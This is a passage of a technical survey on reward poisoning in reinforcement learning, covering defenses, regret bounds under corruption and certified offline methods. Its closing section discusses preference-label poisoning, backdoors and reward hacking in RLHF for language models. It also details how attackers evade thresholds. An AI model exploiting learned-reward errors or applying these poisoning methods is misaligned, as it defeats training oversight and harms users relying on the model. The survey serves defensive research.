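An attacker who knows the threshold can evade it by choosing a larger margin. To beat a threshold of 2 in the seven-action example, the attacker would move the rewards to about 6.67, 8.67 and 6.67, plus a little more to clear the threshold. If the other four rewards are low enough to leave alone, the Euclidean size of the attack grows by about 13%, from 6.2 to 7.0, and the agent's reward falls from 7.33 to 3. Banihashem and colleagues acknowledge that a strategic attacker would make this kind of calculation, but they leave the resulting game to future work. *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning*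 (Nika, Singla and Radanovic, 2023) studies a repeated version in which both sides learn which parameters to use.

### Can the defense do worse than no defense?

The guarantee sets a floor under the defended agent's return but doesn't compare it with what the naive agent would have earned. A 2021 preprint by Banihashem and colleagues makes this comparison. Let $\Delta_\dagger$ be the amount by which the target policy falls short of the best policy on the true rewards, and let $\hat\Delta$ be the amount by which the defense falls short of the target policy on the observed ones. If actions have no effect on transitions, the defense falls short of the best policy by at most

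$$\max\Bigl\{\hat\Delta,\ \tfrac12\bigl(\Delta_\dagger+\varepsilon\bigr)+\hat\Delta-\varepsilon\Bigr\}.$$

For a damaging attack, the defense thus removes about half the harm or more. In the seven-action example, the naive agent falls short by 7 and the defended agent by 2.67, within its bound of 3.67. The preprint gives a weaker bound for actions that have a small effect on transitions.

If actions affect transitions strongly, the defense can be worse than the target policy. This happens when some neighbor of the target policy returns especially often to the state-action pairs that the target policy favors. The attacker may have lowered the rewards there to make that neighbor look worse, and the target policy then collects more of the hidden reward than the defense does. The preprint proves that whenever the target policy has this advantage for a tight pair, the defense can be worse than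 the target policy by an arbitrarily large amount, depending on the true reward. The floor still holds in these cases, so the defended agent misses a gain but does not suffer an unexpected loss.

### The experiments

In the chain of four states, each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent to a random state. The discount factor is 0.99, the attacker's margin is 0.1, and the defender's threshold is 0.2. As before, the target policy always goes right, while the best policy moves toward the middle.

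To promote the target, the attack changes rewards in the second and fourth states as well as the third. In the third state, it lowers the reward for going left from 0.5 to 0.07 and raises the reward for going right to 0.61. It also lowers the reward for going right in the second state from 0.5 to 0.13, which makes going left in the third state less attractive because that move leads back to the second state. In the fourth state, it raises the reward for going right to 0.19.

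| Policy | Score on true rewards | Score on observed rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy for the true rewards | 0.34 | $-0.03$ |
| Target policy | $-0.42$ | 0.11 |
| Defense | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The defense recovers about 59% of the reward lost to the attack. Under the defense, the agent goes left in the third state with probability 0.94, which keeps it away from the fourth state most of the time. When it does reach the fourth state, it still goes right, as the target policy does, while the best policy would turn back. If the observed rewards had been genuine, the defense would have reduced the agent's reward by 0.08 per step.

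Banihashem and colleagues also tested a navigation task with 9 states and 2 actions and a grid world with 18 states and 4 actions. They varied the attacker's margin and the defender's threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. In the navigation task, the target policy scores $-0.26$ and the best policy scores 0.45. In the grid world, these scores are $-1.75$ and $-0.70$. The defense did much better than the target policy in both tasks when the threshold was at least as large as the margin. With a smaller threshold, the agent followed the target policy, as the theory predicts.

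The noise tests are more informative about practical use, because the defense depends on finding exact ties. One test added random errors to the true rewards before the attacker saw them, and another added them to the poisoned rewards before the defender saw them. The errors had standard deviations of up to 0.5, and each result is an average over 100 runs. The defended agent did better than the undefended one throughout, but noise after the attack did more damage because it hid some of the tight pairs.

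In the seven-action example, if noise turns the observed rewards into 7.02, 8 and 6.97, only action 1 is tight. The defender mixes actions 1 and 4, expects 7.51 and earns 6.5, so the guarantee fails. Treating every action whose gap is within 0.1 of the smallest as tight would fix this. In the experiments, a tolerance of 0.1 helped with noisy rewards, but it could lower the score when there was no noise, because the defender then wrongly treated some state-action pairs as tight. Banihashem and colleagues have no systematic way to choose the tolerance.

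The method is fast for small problems. On a laptop, finding the defense for a chain of 100 states took 1.8 seconds, compared with 0.13 seconds for the attack. All these experiments used an attacker with the Euclidean cost the defender assumed, so they don't measure how much a wrong assumption would matter.

### Attackers who do not fit the model

The defender needs the transition probabilities to compute each $g_{s,a}$. If it has to estimate them, gaps that are truly equal will look slightly different, which causes the same trouble as noise in the rewards. Banihashem and colleagues also assume there are few enough states to list in a table, and leave larger problems to future work.

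They also assume that the agent visits every state under every policy. If the target policy never reached some state, a neighboring policy that differed only in its action there would have the same return. The target policy could not beat that neighbor by any margin, so the attacker's problem would have no solution.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues drop this requirement and ask only that the target's actions look best in the states the target policy visits. They measure the size of an attack by counting only the changes to rewards that the learning agent receives, so the attacker can leave the rewards of the target's actions alone and make the alternatives look worse. Once the agent follows the target policy, this total barely grows.

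A convex program determines whether such an attack is possible by computing the largest margin that the attacker can create without changing the target's own rewards. Attacks that need little poisoning exist exactly when this margin is positive. Experiments tested this prediction on learned linear approximations of three simulated control tasks, with 100 environments predicted to be vulnerable and 100 predicted to be robust for each task. Attacks succeeded in 97% to 100% of the environments predicted to be vulnerable and failed in 88% to 95% of those predicted to be robust, depending on the task and the measure of success.

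The defense of Banihashem and colleagues would work well on the resulting rewards if it were given them in a table. If the example had only actions 1, 4 and 7, this attacker could leave the reward for action 4 at 3 and lower the other two to 2. The defender would then choose each action with equal probability, expect 2.33 and earn 7.33 on average. The guarantee holds because this attack never inflates a reward.

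Other attackers leave no reliable pattern. The attacker in *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) doesn't know the environment and learns about it by watching a series of agents. It minimizes the average size of its changes plus a fixed penalty for every step on which an agent departs from the target policy, so it may tolerate some departures. It therefore has no reason to leave gaps of exactly equal size.

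The attacker in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) corrupts the rewards on a fraction of time steps to minimize the agent's return within a soft budget, and has no target policy. A defender who assumed a targeted attack would treat the policy that looks best as the attacker's choice and could turn the agent away from a good policy. Assuming a limit on the size of the changes, as in the earlier sections, suits this attacker better.

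### Training in several environments

Bouhaddi and Adi (2023), in *Multi-Environment Training Against Reward Poisoning Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, propose a defense that trains the agent in several environments with different transition probabilities and does not try to reconstruct the true rewards. The agent averages its estimates of each action's value across the environments, weighted by how often it trains in each, and takes the action with the highest average. Their attacker also minimizes the Euclidean size of its changes, but it has a limit on each change and on how many rounds the agent may depart from the target policy.

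Defenses that average an action's value across environments rely on the attacker being unable to poison every environment without detection. If the agent trains equally in ten environments and the attacker inflates an action's value by 5 in one of them, the average rises by only 0.5. That can still change the agent's choice, and an attacker who can make the same change in all ten raises the average by the full 5.

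A detector compares how much the observed rewards vary across environments with how much genuine rewards would vary, and raises an alarm if the ratio of the first to the second exceeds a threshold. The defender must therefore know what the genuine rewards should look like in each environment. The detector would also miss an attacker who shifted a reward by the same amount in every environment, because this leaves the variance unchanged.

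Bouhaddi and Adi say their method has provable guarantees, but they prove no theorem and report no experimental results. They leave a comparison with existing defenses to future work.

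## What can be guaranteed when rewards are corrupted during learning?

An agent that learns by trial and error receives one reward for each action instead of a full reward table, and an attacker can alter that reward before the agent sees it. Earlier sections assumed a limit on how far the whole table could be from the truth. For a learner, the usual limit is a corruption budget, which caps the number of episodes the attacker alters or the total size of its changes. If the budget is small compared with the amount of data, most rewards are genuine, and the agent can correct early mistakes by collecting more rewards.

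### Regret under a corruption budget

*Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) sets up the standard model. An agent plays $T$ episodes of $H$ steps each. The MDP stays the same except in $C$ corrupted episodes, where an adversary can choose any rewards and transitions. Before each episode, the adversary sees the agent's randomized policy and the full history. The agent knows neither $C$ nor which episodes are corrupted.

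Regret over time adds up how much the agent loses by not following the best policy from the start. If $\pi_t$ is the policy in episode $t$, $r$ is the true reward and $J$ now stands for the expected total reward of one episode, then

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Bigl[\max_\pi J(\pi,r)-J(\pi_t,r)\Bigr].$$

The best regret bounds typically have the form $\sqrt T+C$, up to logarithms and factors that depend on the number of states, actions and steps. The first term is the regret from learning an unknown MDP without an attacker, and no algorithm can improve on its growth in the worst case. The second is the additional regret from corruption. Dividing by $T$ gives an average regret per episode of $1/\sqrt T+C/T$, which goes to zero as $T$ grows if the share of episodes the attacker alters also goes to zero.

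Standard learners can lose far more than this. Many are optimistic, meaning they take the action whose reward could plausibly be highest. In a bandit problem with $T$ rounds, a typical rule scores an action by its average reward so far plus a bonus of $\sqrt{2\ln T/N}$, where $N$ is the number of times the learner has tried it. Suppose action 1 always pays 1, action 2 always pays 0.8, and $T$ is a million. An attacker replaces the reward of action 1 with 0 whenever the learner tries it, so its score is just the bonus, which falls to 0.79 by the 44th try. Action 2 always scores above 0.8, so the learner tries action 1 at most 44 times. These false rewards cause a regret of nearly 200,000.

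A learner that knows the budget can protect itself with a larger bonus. If the attacker can change at most $C$ rewards by at most 1 each, it can shift an average over $N$ rewards by at most $C/N$. Adding $C/N$ to the bonus keeps the score of action 1 above its true reward, so the learner keeps trying it until the genuine rewards outweigh the false ones. Lykouris and colleagues use a similar term in their algorithm.

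### What the attacker sees before it acts

If the attacker can change only rewards and must choose its changes before each episode starts, a learner can keep its regret on the order of $\sqrt T+C$ without knowing $C$. Here $C$ is the sum, over all episodes, of the most that the changes could alter any policy's return. *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) surveys algorithms for MDPs in which an adversary picks a new reward function for every episode while the transitions stay fixed. The best of these algorithms have regret that grows like $\sqrt T$ when measured on the adversary's rewards. Their regret on the true rewards is at most $2C$ higher, for the same reason as in the bandit result described earlier.

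An attacker who sees the learner's action first can do more damage with the same budget, because it only has to change rewards that the learner receives. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (2024) calls this strong corruption, as opposed to weak corruption, whose level does not depend on the chosen action. The paper determines the gap in best possible regret between the two cases for linear bandits, where each action has $d$ features and its expected reward is a weighted sum of them.

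A simple example shows why strong corruption can cause regret of about $dC$ instead of $C$. One of $d$ actions gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0, but the attacker changes the good action's first $C$ rewards to 0. In the first $dC/2$ rounds, the learner can try at most half of the actions $C$ or more times. If the good action is among the rest, the learner has seen only zeros and its regret is at least $dC/2-C$. *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024) applies this kind of argument to an MDP with four states and $d$ actions, and likewise counts the regret over the first $dC/2$ visits to a state.

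Di and Gu reach this limit in a harder problem, where the true rewards can also change from round to round. Learners in such problems estimate the rewards of actions they did not take by dividing each observed reward by the probability of the action that earned it. If the learner takes an action 1% of the time, an attacker who adds 0.1 to that action's reward shifts the estimate by 10. An attacker can therefore do more damage with the same budget by waiting for rare actions. Di and Gu's algorithm still achieves a regret of about $d\sqrt T+dC$ for general action sets, where the best earlier bound was $\sqrt{d^3T}+dC$. With 25 features, the first term is five times smaller than before. The second term matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors, but the algorithm has to know $C$.

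### From a multiplied cost to an added one

The first algorithm for MDPs with corrupted rewards and transitions, by Lykouris and colleagues, had a much weaker guarantee. It runs about $\log T$ learners side by side, each using a smaller random share of the episodes than the one before. A learner that uses only one episode in $C$ encounters about one corrupted episode on average, so it can rule out bad actions for the less cautious learners. The algorithm's regret is about $(1+C)\sqrt T+C^2$. *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reduced this to about $\sqrt T+C^2$, though Lykouris and colleagues point out that its method is computationally inefficient.

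Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, then obtained $\sqrt T+C$ without knowing $C$, which matches a known lower bound. They measure the size of the corruption instead of counting corrupted episodes. Rewards are scaled so that an episode's total lies between 0 and 1. If only rewards change, the corruption in an episode is $H$ times the largest change to any reward.

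The table below shows the regret the bounds allow over a million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. A regret of a million would mean losing all the available reward.

| Bound on regret | $C=100$ | $C=10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| $(1+C)\sqrt T+C^2$ | 111,000 | more than a million |
| $\sqrt T+C^2$ | 11,000 | more than a million |
| $\sqrt{(1+C)T}$ | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| $\sqrt T+C$ | 1,100 | 11,000 |

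When $C$ counts corruption in the usual way and the MDP is linear in a set of features, the third bound is the best Wei and colleagues achieve with an efficient algorithm. They also reach $\sqrt T+C$ in this setting, but only with an algorithm that takes too long to run.

*Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026) still gives the sum of $\sqrt T$, the reward corruption and the transition corruption as the best possible order of regret. *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) proves a regret bound that can be smaller than $C$. If the learner sees all the rewards after each episode, its regret is at most about $U+\sqrt{UC}$, plus terms that barely grow with $T$, where $U$ is small when the best actions are clearly better than the others. With $U=1{,}000$ and $C=100{,}000$, $U+\sqrt{UC}$ is 11,000.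 Such a bound is possible only for regret on the corrupted rewards, because regret on the true rewards must grow in proportion to $C$ in the worst case.

### How a learner copes with an unknown budget

COBE, an algorithm by Wei and colleagues, starts from a learner that works well when given a correct limit on the corruption, such as an optimistic learner with the enlarged bonus. If the limit is too low, corrupted rewards can mislead the learner, and if it is too high, the learner tries bad actions for longer than necessary. COBE runs several copies of the learner with different limits and compares their results.

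Copy $i$ is designed for total corruption of at most $2^i$. The lowest limit is about $\sqrt T$, because a lower one would not improve the bound. For a million episodes, the first copy is number 10, with a limit of 1,024.

Before each episode, COBE draws one copy at random to choose the policy. Copy 10 gets at least half of the episodes, copy 11 a quarter, copy 12 an eighth, and so on. A copy that runs in an eighth of the episodes should encounter about an eighth of the corruption. Copy 12 assumes a total corruption of 4,096, so it only has to guard against about 512, plus a margin for chance variation. Copy 11 has to guard against the same amount, a quarter of 2,048. Copies that assume more corruption therefore lose little more reward than those that assume less.

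After each episode, COBE divides every copy's total reward by its share of the episodes to put the totals on the same scale. It then checks whether any copy has fallen behind a more cautious one by more than chance and ordinary learning could explain. If one has, the lowest limit must be wrong, so COBE discards the copy with that limit and restarts the rest from scratch.

With high probability, COBE never discards a copy whose limit is correct. It keeps a copy with an incorrect limit only while that copy collects nearly as much reward as the others. At least one of the others has a correct limit and so performs well, which keeps the total regret near $\sqrt T+C$.

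If one policy beats all others by a margin $\Delta$, the first term of the regret bound for a more elaborate version is the smaller of $\sqrt T$ and $1/\Delta$. With $\Delta=0.01$ and a million episodes, this term falls from 1,000 to 100, again ignoring constants.

### When a fixed share of the data is false

If an attacker can alter a fixed fraction $\varepsilon$ of all episodes, then $C=\varepsilon T$, and the average loss no longer goes to zero. Zhang and colleagues study a powerful attacker of this kind, who sees each action and its outcome before deciding whether to replace the reward and the next state. They prove that for every algorithm there is some MDP on which, with probability at least one quarter, it fails to find a policy within

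$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2(1-\gamma)}$$

of the best return, even with unlimited data. With $\varepsilon=1\%$ and $\gamma=0.9$, this is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 10. The proof uses two MDPs with no good policy in common. By altering a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the episodes, the attacker can make one look like the other.

Their positive results leave a gap. Natural policy gradient, a standard method that improves the policy in small steps, finds a policy within order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ of the best if the false rewards are bounded. If the rewards can be arbitrarily large, a version that filters the data gets within order $\varepsilon^{1/4}$. For $\varepsilon=1\%$, these bounds are 0.1 and 0.32, ignoring constant factors. Both results assume that the value of each action is linear in known features. The filtering algorithm doesn't need to know $\varepsilon$.

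Arbitrarily large false rewards are a problem for any learner that takes plain averages. Q-learning estimates each action's long-term value and moves the estimate slightly toward every new observation. Maity and Mitra (2024), in *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards*, prove that corrupting a small fraction of the rewards can make the estimate's error arbitrarily large. Their version of Q-learning uses all the rewards observed so far and estimates their average with a method that a few extreme values cannot shift far.

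*Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) extends this approach to a learner that updates only the state-action pair it is visiting. The learner's error consists of a term that shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$, where $T$ now counts steps, and a term of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ that doesn't depend on the size of the false rewards. The paper also proves a lower bound that holds even if the learner sees a reward for every state-action pair at each step.

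The square root comes from rewards that are rare but large. Suppose an action's true reward is 10 once in a hundred times and 0 otherwise, so its average is 0.1 and its variance is about 1. Another action's true reward is always 0, but an attacker replaces 1% of its rewards with 10. The data look the same in both cases, so the learner can't tell them apart however much data it collects, even though the true averages differ by 0.1, which is $\sqrt{0.01}$.

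*Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) also handles false information about the state. If only rewards are corrupted, the error that remains with unlimited data is the lowest possible. The algorithm divides learning into long blocks and must store every sample in a block.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

Offline learning is harder to protect because an agent that learns from recorded data cannot retry an action. In the usual model, which *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) also adopts, the attacker inspects the whole dataset and then alters up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the records in any way. A guarantee also requires data coverage, which means enough examples of good behavior in the dataset. If only 20 of 10,000 records show the best action, an attacker who can rewrite 0.2% of the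 data can falsify all 20.

*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) certifies individual decisions by splitting the data and taking a vote. A hash function turns each recorded trajectory into a number, which determines the group the trajectory joins. A standard algorithm then trains a separate policy on each group, and at every state the agent takes the action that most of these policies select. Each trajectory's group depends only on that trajectory, so adding or removing one trajectory affects only one group and one vote.

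An attack that adds or removes up to $K$ trajectories can change at most $K$ votes. Each changed vote can move from the winning action to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two, so the decision is safe if the winner leads by more than $2K$. Suppose 50 policies vote 32 to 12 for braking over accelerating, with the rest split among other actions. The lead is 20, so the agent would still brake after an attack that adds or removes up to 9 trajectories. Altering one reward counts as removing a trajectory and adding another, because the altered trajectory may be assigned to a different group, so the certificate covers up to four altered trajectories.

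Wu and colleagues define the certificate for a clean dataset, but it also applies to one that may be poisoned. If the lead on that dataset is more than $2K$, the clean data would have produced the same decision. The decision may still be bad, because the certificate shows only that the attack didn't change it.

Some moments are easier to attack than others. In the video game Pong, one wrong move as the ball reaches the paddle loses the round. To protect such moments, Wu and colleagues also let the agent add up votes from several recent states, since good actions often stay the same from one step to the next. They certify the total reward as well, by following every sequence of actions a poisoned agent might take and finding the worst. The number of sequences grows exponentially, and this certification works only if actions have predictable results.

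Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this search by adding noise during training. They use differential privacy, a technique developed to keep a trained model from revealing whether any one person's data was used. It ensures that changing a few records barely changes the probability of each possible training outcome. If the clean data would give an average return of $J$, and returns lie between 0 and $b$, then the poisoned data give at least

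$$e^{-\eta}(J-b\delta),$$

where $\eta$ and $\delta$ describe the privacy guarantee and generally grow with the number of altered records. With $J=16$, $b=20$, $\eta=0.5$ and $\delta=0.01$, the guaranteed return is about 9.6.

They compared the two methods on Atari games, using 50 policies for each. In Freeway, both agents scored about 16.5 on clean data, about a sixth less than the 20.1 an agent scored without any defense. The average decision withstood an attack of size 58.7 with noisy training and 10.1 with voting. In Breakout, those sizes were 7.6 and 6.6.

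Liu and colleagues also report that in Freeway their method guarantees at least half of the original return with 7.17% of the trajectories poisoned, compared with 0.008% for voting. The voting figure is hard to interpret, because 0.008% of their 976 trajectories is less than one trajectory. The voting method also had to use games of at most 400 steps, instead of 2,000, to keep its search manageable.

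### A repeated game against an adaptive attacker

The previous section left open what happens when an attacker adjusts its margin to the defense. Nika and colleagues study this as a game of $T$ rounds. In each round, the environment produces new true rewards, and the attacker picks a parameter, such as the margin by which its target policy should look best. The defender sees the whole poisoned reward table, guesses the parameter, and computes a policy. Afterwards, the defender learns only how well that policy did on the true rewards. The attacker learns the defender's guess, the defender's policy, and the probabilities with which the defender chose.

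In their experiments, the defender computes its policy by solving the maximin problem of Banihashem and colleagues, with its guess in place of the true margin. An algorithm called Exp3 chooses the guess from a set of candidates. It keeps a weight for each candidate, draws one at random in proportion to the weights (some versions add a little extra exploration), and raises the weights of candidates that do well. The defender sees a score only for the candidate it used, so Exp3 divides that score by the probability of choosing that candidate to avoid underrating those it rarely chooses.

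With $D$ candidates and $T$ rounds, the defender's regret is at most of order $\sqrt{TD\ln D}$. For 20 candidates and 10,000 rounds, this is about 770, or 0.08 per round on a scale from 0 to 1, ignoring constant factors. If the environment can choose the true rewards adversarially, even a defense that sees the true rewards and the attacker's probabilities after every round cannot avoid regret of order $\sqrt T$.

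The bound compares the defender with the single best guess in hindsight, so the defender can have low regret and still do badly if every candidate guess leads to a poor policy. The comparison also holds the attacker's choices fixed, although an adaptive attacker would have responded differently to a defender who always made the same guess.

If the true rewards come from a fixed distribution, a second algorithm does better. Its regret grows only like $\log T$ against an attacker who never changes its parameter, and like $T^{1/4}$ or $T^{1/3}$ against attackers who use certain standard learning methods. But after every round it needs the full table of true rewards and the attacker's probabilities, which few defenders could observe.

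Nika and colleagues also prove that a defender needs both the poisoned rewards and a model of the attack to keep up with this benchmark. Regret can grow in proportion to $T$ if the defender ignores the poisoned rewards and learns only from past results, or uses them without knowing which of two kinds of attack produced them.

They tested the Exp3 defense on the navigation task from the previous section, using 20 candidate margins from 0 to 0.95. Over 10,000 rounds, regret grew steadily for an agent with no defense and for one that always guessed a margin of 0.5, but its growth slowed for the Exp3 defense. An agent that used Exp3 to choose directly among all 512 deterministic policies began to improve only late in the run. Their attacker made the smallest change that would achieve its margin, which leaves the margin visible in the poisoned rewards. Learning the margin should therefore matter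 more against attacks that hide it.

### Which policies can an attacker reach cheaply?

The defenses so far try to make the learner robust, while Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues ask whether the environment already protects an ordinary learner. In a linear MDP, each state-action pair has a list of $d$ features $\phi(s,a)$, and its expected reward at step $h$ is $\langle\phi(s,a),\theta_h\rangle$, where $\theta_h$ is a list of weights. The transition probabilities are also linear in the features. An attack is efficient if the total size of its reward changes grows more slowly than the number of episodes $T$ and the learner follows the attacker's target policy in all but a vanishing share of episodes.

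The convex program from the previous section tests for this. It searches for false weights $\theta_h^\dagger$ that make the target policy look best by the largest possible gap $\epsilon$, subject to three constraints. In every state the target policy visits, its action must have a long-term value at least $\epsilon$ higher than any other action's. The false weights must leave the rewards of the target's own actions unchanged. Their Euclidean norm must be at most $\sqrt d$, the same limit as for the true weights.

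If the largest gap is positive, the attacker can steer every learner whose regret grows more slowly than $T$ while corrupting the rewards only a little. If the gap is zero or negative, no false weights can make the target policy strictly best without changing that policy's own rewards, so the attacker would have to keep corrupting rewards for as long as the learner runs.

When rewards are linear in shared features, an attacker can be unable to make its target action the best one. Suppose an agent makes a single choice among three actions, and the target's features are the average of the other two actions' features. The target's reward must then be the average of their rewards, so at least one of them is as good as the target, and the largest possible gap between the target's reward and the best alternative's is zero. If another action has twice the target's features and the target's reward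 is 0.4, that action's reward must be 0.8, and the gap is at best $-0.4$. In an ordinary reward table, each reward has its own feature, so the attacker can lower the alternatives one by one, and only a limit on how far it can lower them protects the agent.

A non-positive gap is proven to prevent an attacker from steering one standard learner, LSVI-UCB, to the target policy with little reward corruption. Other learners could still be vulnerable. The result covers only one target policy at a time and does not rule out an attacker who just wants the agent to do badly. The test also requires the defender to know the transitions and the true rewards of the target policy's actions, or to estimate them from trusted data.

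In the three simulated tasks described earlier, the attacker's goals were to make a two-legged robot run backward, a car climb the wrong hill, and a pendulum stay at a right angle instead of upright. A neural network produced the linear approximations of these tasks, and retraining it could change the test's result for the same task. The result therefore describes a learned representation, not the task itself, and Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues say that it may not hold for the original environment.

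Up to 12% of the test's "robust" results were wrong, and these are the most worrying errors for a defender. The test is therefore more useful for finding weaknesses than for declaring an agent safe. A defender could run it on the few behaviors that would do the most harm. If one of them is easy to induce, the defender could protect the reward signal more carefully or choose different features, as long as the features are still rich enough to describe the true rewards.

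### How these guarantees differ from maximin

Only the repeated game uses worst-case planning to choose what the agent does.

| Approach | What limits the attacker | What the agent is guaranteed | Is the policy chosen for its worst case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin planning | The true reward is in a known set | A minimum return | Yes |
| Regret bounds | A total budget, which may be unknown | A limit on the total loss while learning | No |
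| Voting or noisy training | A number of altered records | The same decision, or a minimum return | No, the worst case is computed after training |
| Repeated game | A known kind of attack with an unknown parameter | Nearly the score of the best fixed guess | Yes, in every round |

Optimistic learners and maximin planners treat uncertainty in opposite ways. When each reward has its own interval, the maximin planner subtracts the interval's radius, while the robust optimistic learner adds $C/N$. The learner can do this because it will soon observe the true reward of an action that looks too good, once the attacker's budget runs out. Zhang and colleagues similarly note that methods that train for the worst case often lose performance even without corruption, while their own algorithm learns as well as a standard one in that case.

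Suppose the true rewards are 1 and 0.8, as in the earlier example, and an attacker falsifies 1,000 rewards during a million rounds. A bound of $\sqrt T+C$ limits the learner's total loss to about 2,000, ignoring constant factors. A maximin planner that allows for an inflation of 0.5 in the first reward always takes action 2 and loses 200,000.

If the true reward of action 1 is 0.5 and the attacker raises it to 1 every time, the planner now does better than the learner. The planner still takes action 2, which is now the best choice, and loses nothing. The learner never sees the true reward for action 1, so it keeps taking that action and loses 0.3 per round, or about 300,000 in total. The regret bound still holds, but the attacker's changes add up to about 500,000, so the bound guarantees less than the learner would earn by always taking the worse action.

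## Does worst-case optimization protect language models trained on learned rewards?

Worst-case optimization can stop a language model from exploiting some errors in a learned reward, but not errors shared by every reward in the admissible set. The experiments with worst-case rewards described below test only accidental errors or untargeted noise, not an attacker who chooses which preferences to falsify.

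### How a learned reward goes wrong

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two responses to the same prompt and say which they prefer. Developers then train a reward model to predict these choices. It is typically a copy of the language model with an extra linear layer that outputs a score, as *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that a person prefers response $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

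$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}},$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$. A gap of one point means a 73% chance of preferring the better response.

The language model is the policy, the prompt is the state and the whole response is the action. Developers train the policy to raise the expected score of its responses, usually with a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. Best-of-$n$, or rejection sampling, takes less compute than this training. It generates $n$ responses and returns the one with the highest score.

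An attacker can corrupt the reward model by flipping preference labels or inserting false comparisons. *SAFER* (2025) cites attacks that manipulated models by flipping only 0.3% of the labels, and others that planted a backdoor by poisoning 0.5% of the data.

Reward models also make mistakes without an attacker. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) describes a toy problem with eight prompts, eight responses and a perfectly consistent annotator. The comparisons covered only some responses, and both the reward model and the policy trained on it ended up far from correct. Optimization makes such errors worse because it pushes the policy toward responses that the reward model overrates. The score keeps rising while response quality stalls or falls, which researchers call reward hacking or overoptimization.

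Both problems fit the same objective:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{r\in\mathcal R}\ \mathbb E_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr].$$

Ordinary reward errors and poisoning call for different admissible sets, however. Ordinary errors tend to be largest for responses unlike those in the training data, but an attacker can put errors where the data look plentiful and reliable.

### Taking the lowest score in an ensemble

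Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, train several reward models and give each response the lowest of their scores, $\min_i r_i(x,y)$. Computing the inner minimum only means comparing a few numbers. But the adversary can then use a different reward model for every response, so the admissible set is the state-action-rectangular enclosure of the list of models. Yan and colleagues instead write the objective with one reward model for all responses, which is never more pessimistic:

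$$\min_i\ \mathbb E\bigl[r_i(x,y)\bigr]\ \ge\ \mathbb E\bigl[\min_i r_i(x,y)\bigr].$$

In the earlier example, where two reward functions each give 1 to a different action, an even mixture guarantees one half per step, but taking the minimum for each action separately gives every policy a score of 0. When discussing their training, however, Yan and colleagues describe taking the lowest score, which is closer to the first version.

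Taking a minimum also requires scores on a common scale. Human comparisons reveal only score differences between responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to every score for a prompt fits the data equally well. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that the minimum is meaningless if these constants differ between models. They add a small term to the training objective that pushes the sum of the two scores in each comparison toward zero.

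Coste and colleagues tested their method on a policy with 1.4 billion parameters. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges to label the training data for five much smaller reward models. In one version, they mislabeled 25% of the comparisons to imitate disagreement among annotators. Best-of-$n$ sampling did not overoptimize when it ranked responses by the lowest of the five scores, even at 12,500 responses per prompt. The final score from the 7-billion-parameter model was about 30% higher than with a single small reward model on clean labels and about 75% higher on noisy ones. Averaging the five scores led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy.

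With PPO, optimizing the minimum reward across several reward models reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty eliminated it. With a single reward model, eliminating it required a penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably lowered the final score.

Yan and colleagues use a weighted average of the worst case and a nominal score, as Xu and Mannor proposed for ordinary MDPs. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used a reward model with five output heads on a shared base. Each head outputs a mean and a standard deviation, and the head with the smallest standard deviation supplies the nominal score. After 800 training steps, putting a weight of 0.4 on the nominal score gave 2.42% higher average benchmark accuracy than standard training, and a weight of 0.6 gave 2.03%. The benchmarks test abilities such as reasoning and arithmetic, so they are indirect evidence of whether people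 would prefer the responses.

They also tried rewards that were random noise. Over 200 steps, training on a constant reward did the least harm, training on the minimum of several random rewards did more, and training on a single random reward did the most. The minimum varies less than a single random score, so the policy has less noise to optimize for.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the mean and the minimum are two ends of one scale. Their adversary can shift probability toward the lower scores but pays a KL cost of strength $\tau$ for doing so. The resulting score is

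$$-\tau\ln\Bigl(\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k e^{-r_i(x,y)/\tau}\Bigr),$$

which approaches the mean when $\tau$ is large and the minimum when it is small. If four models give a response 2 and one gives it $-1$, the mean is 1.4, the minimum is $-1$, and $\tau=1$ gives 0.43.

Coste and colleagues also tested a rule that subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean. Hahami and colleagues show that this rule matches their formula exactly for normally distributed scores, with a multiple of $1/(2\tau)$. For other distributions, the penalty can be too large. In the example, $\tau=0.2$ gives $-2.2$, which is lower than all five models' scores for the response. Five models also give a poor estimate of the variance, with a typical error of about 71%.

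### A region around the fitted model

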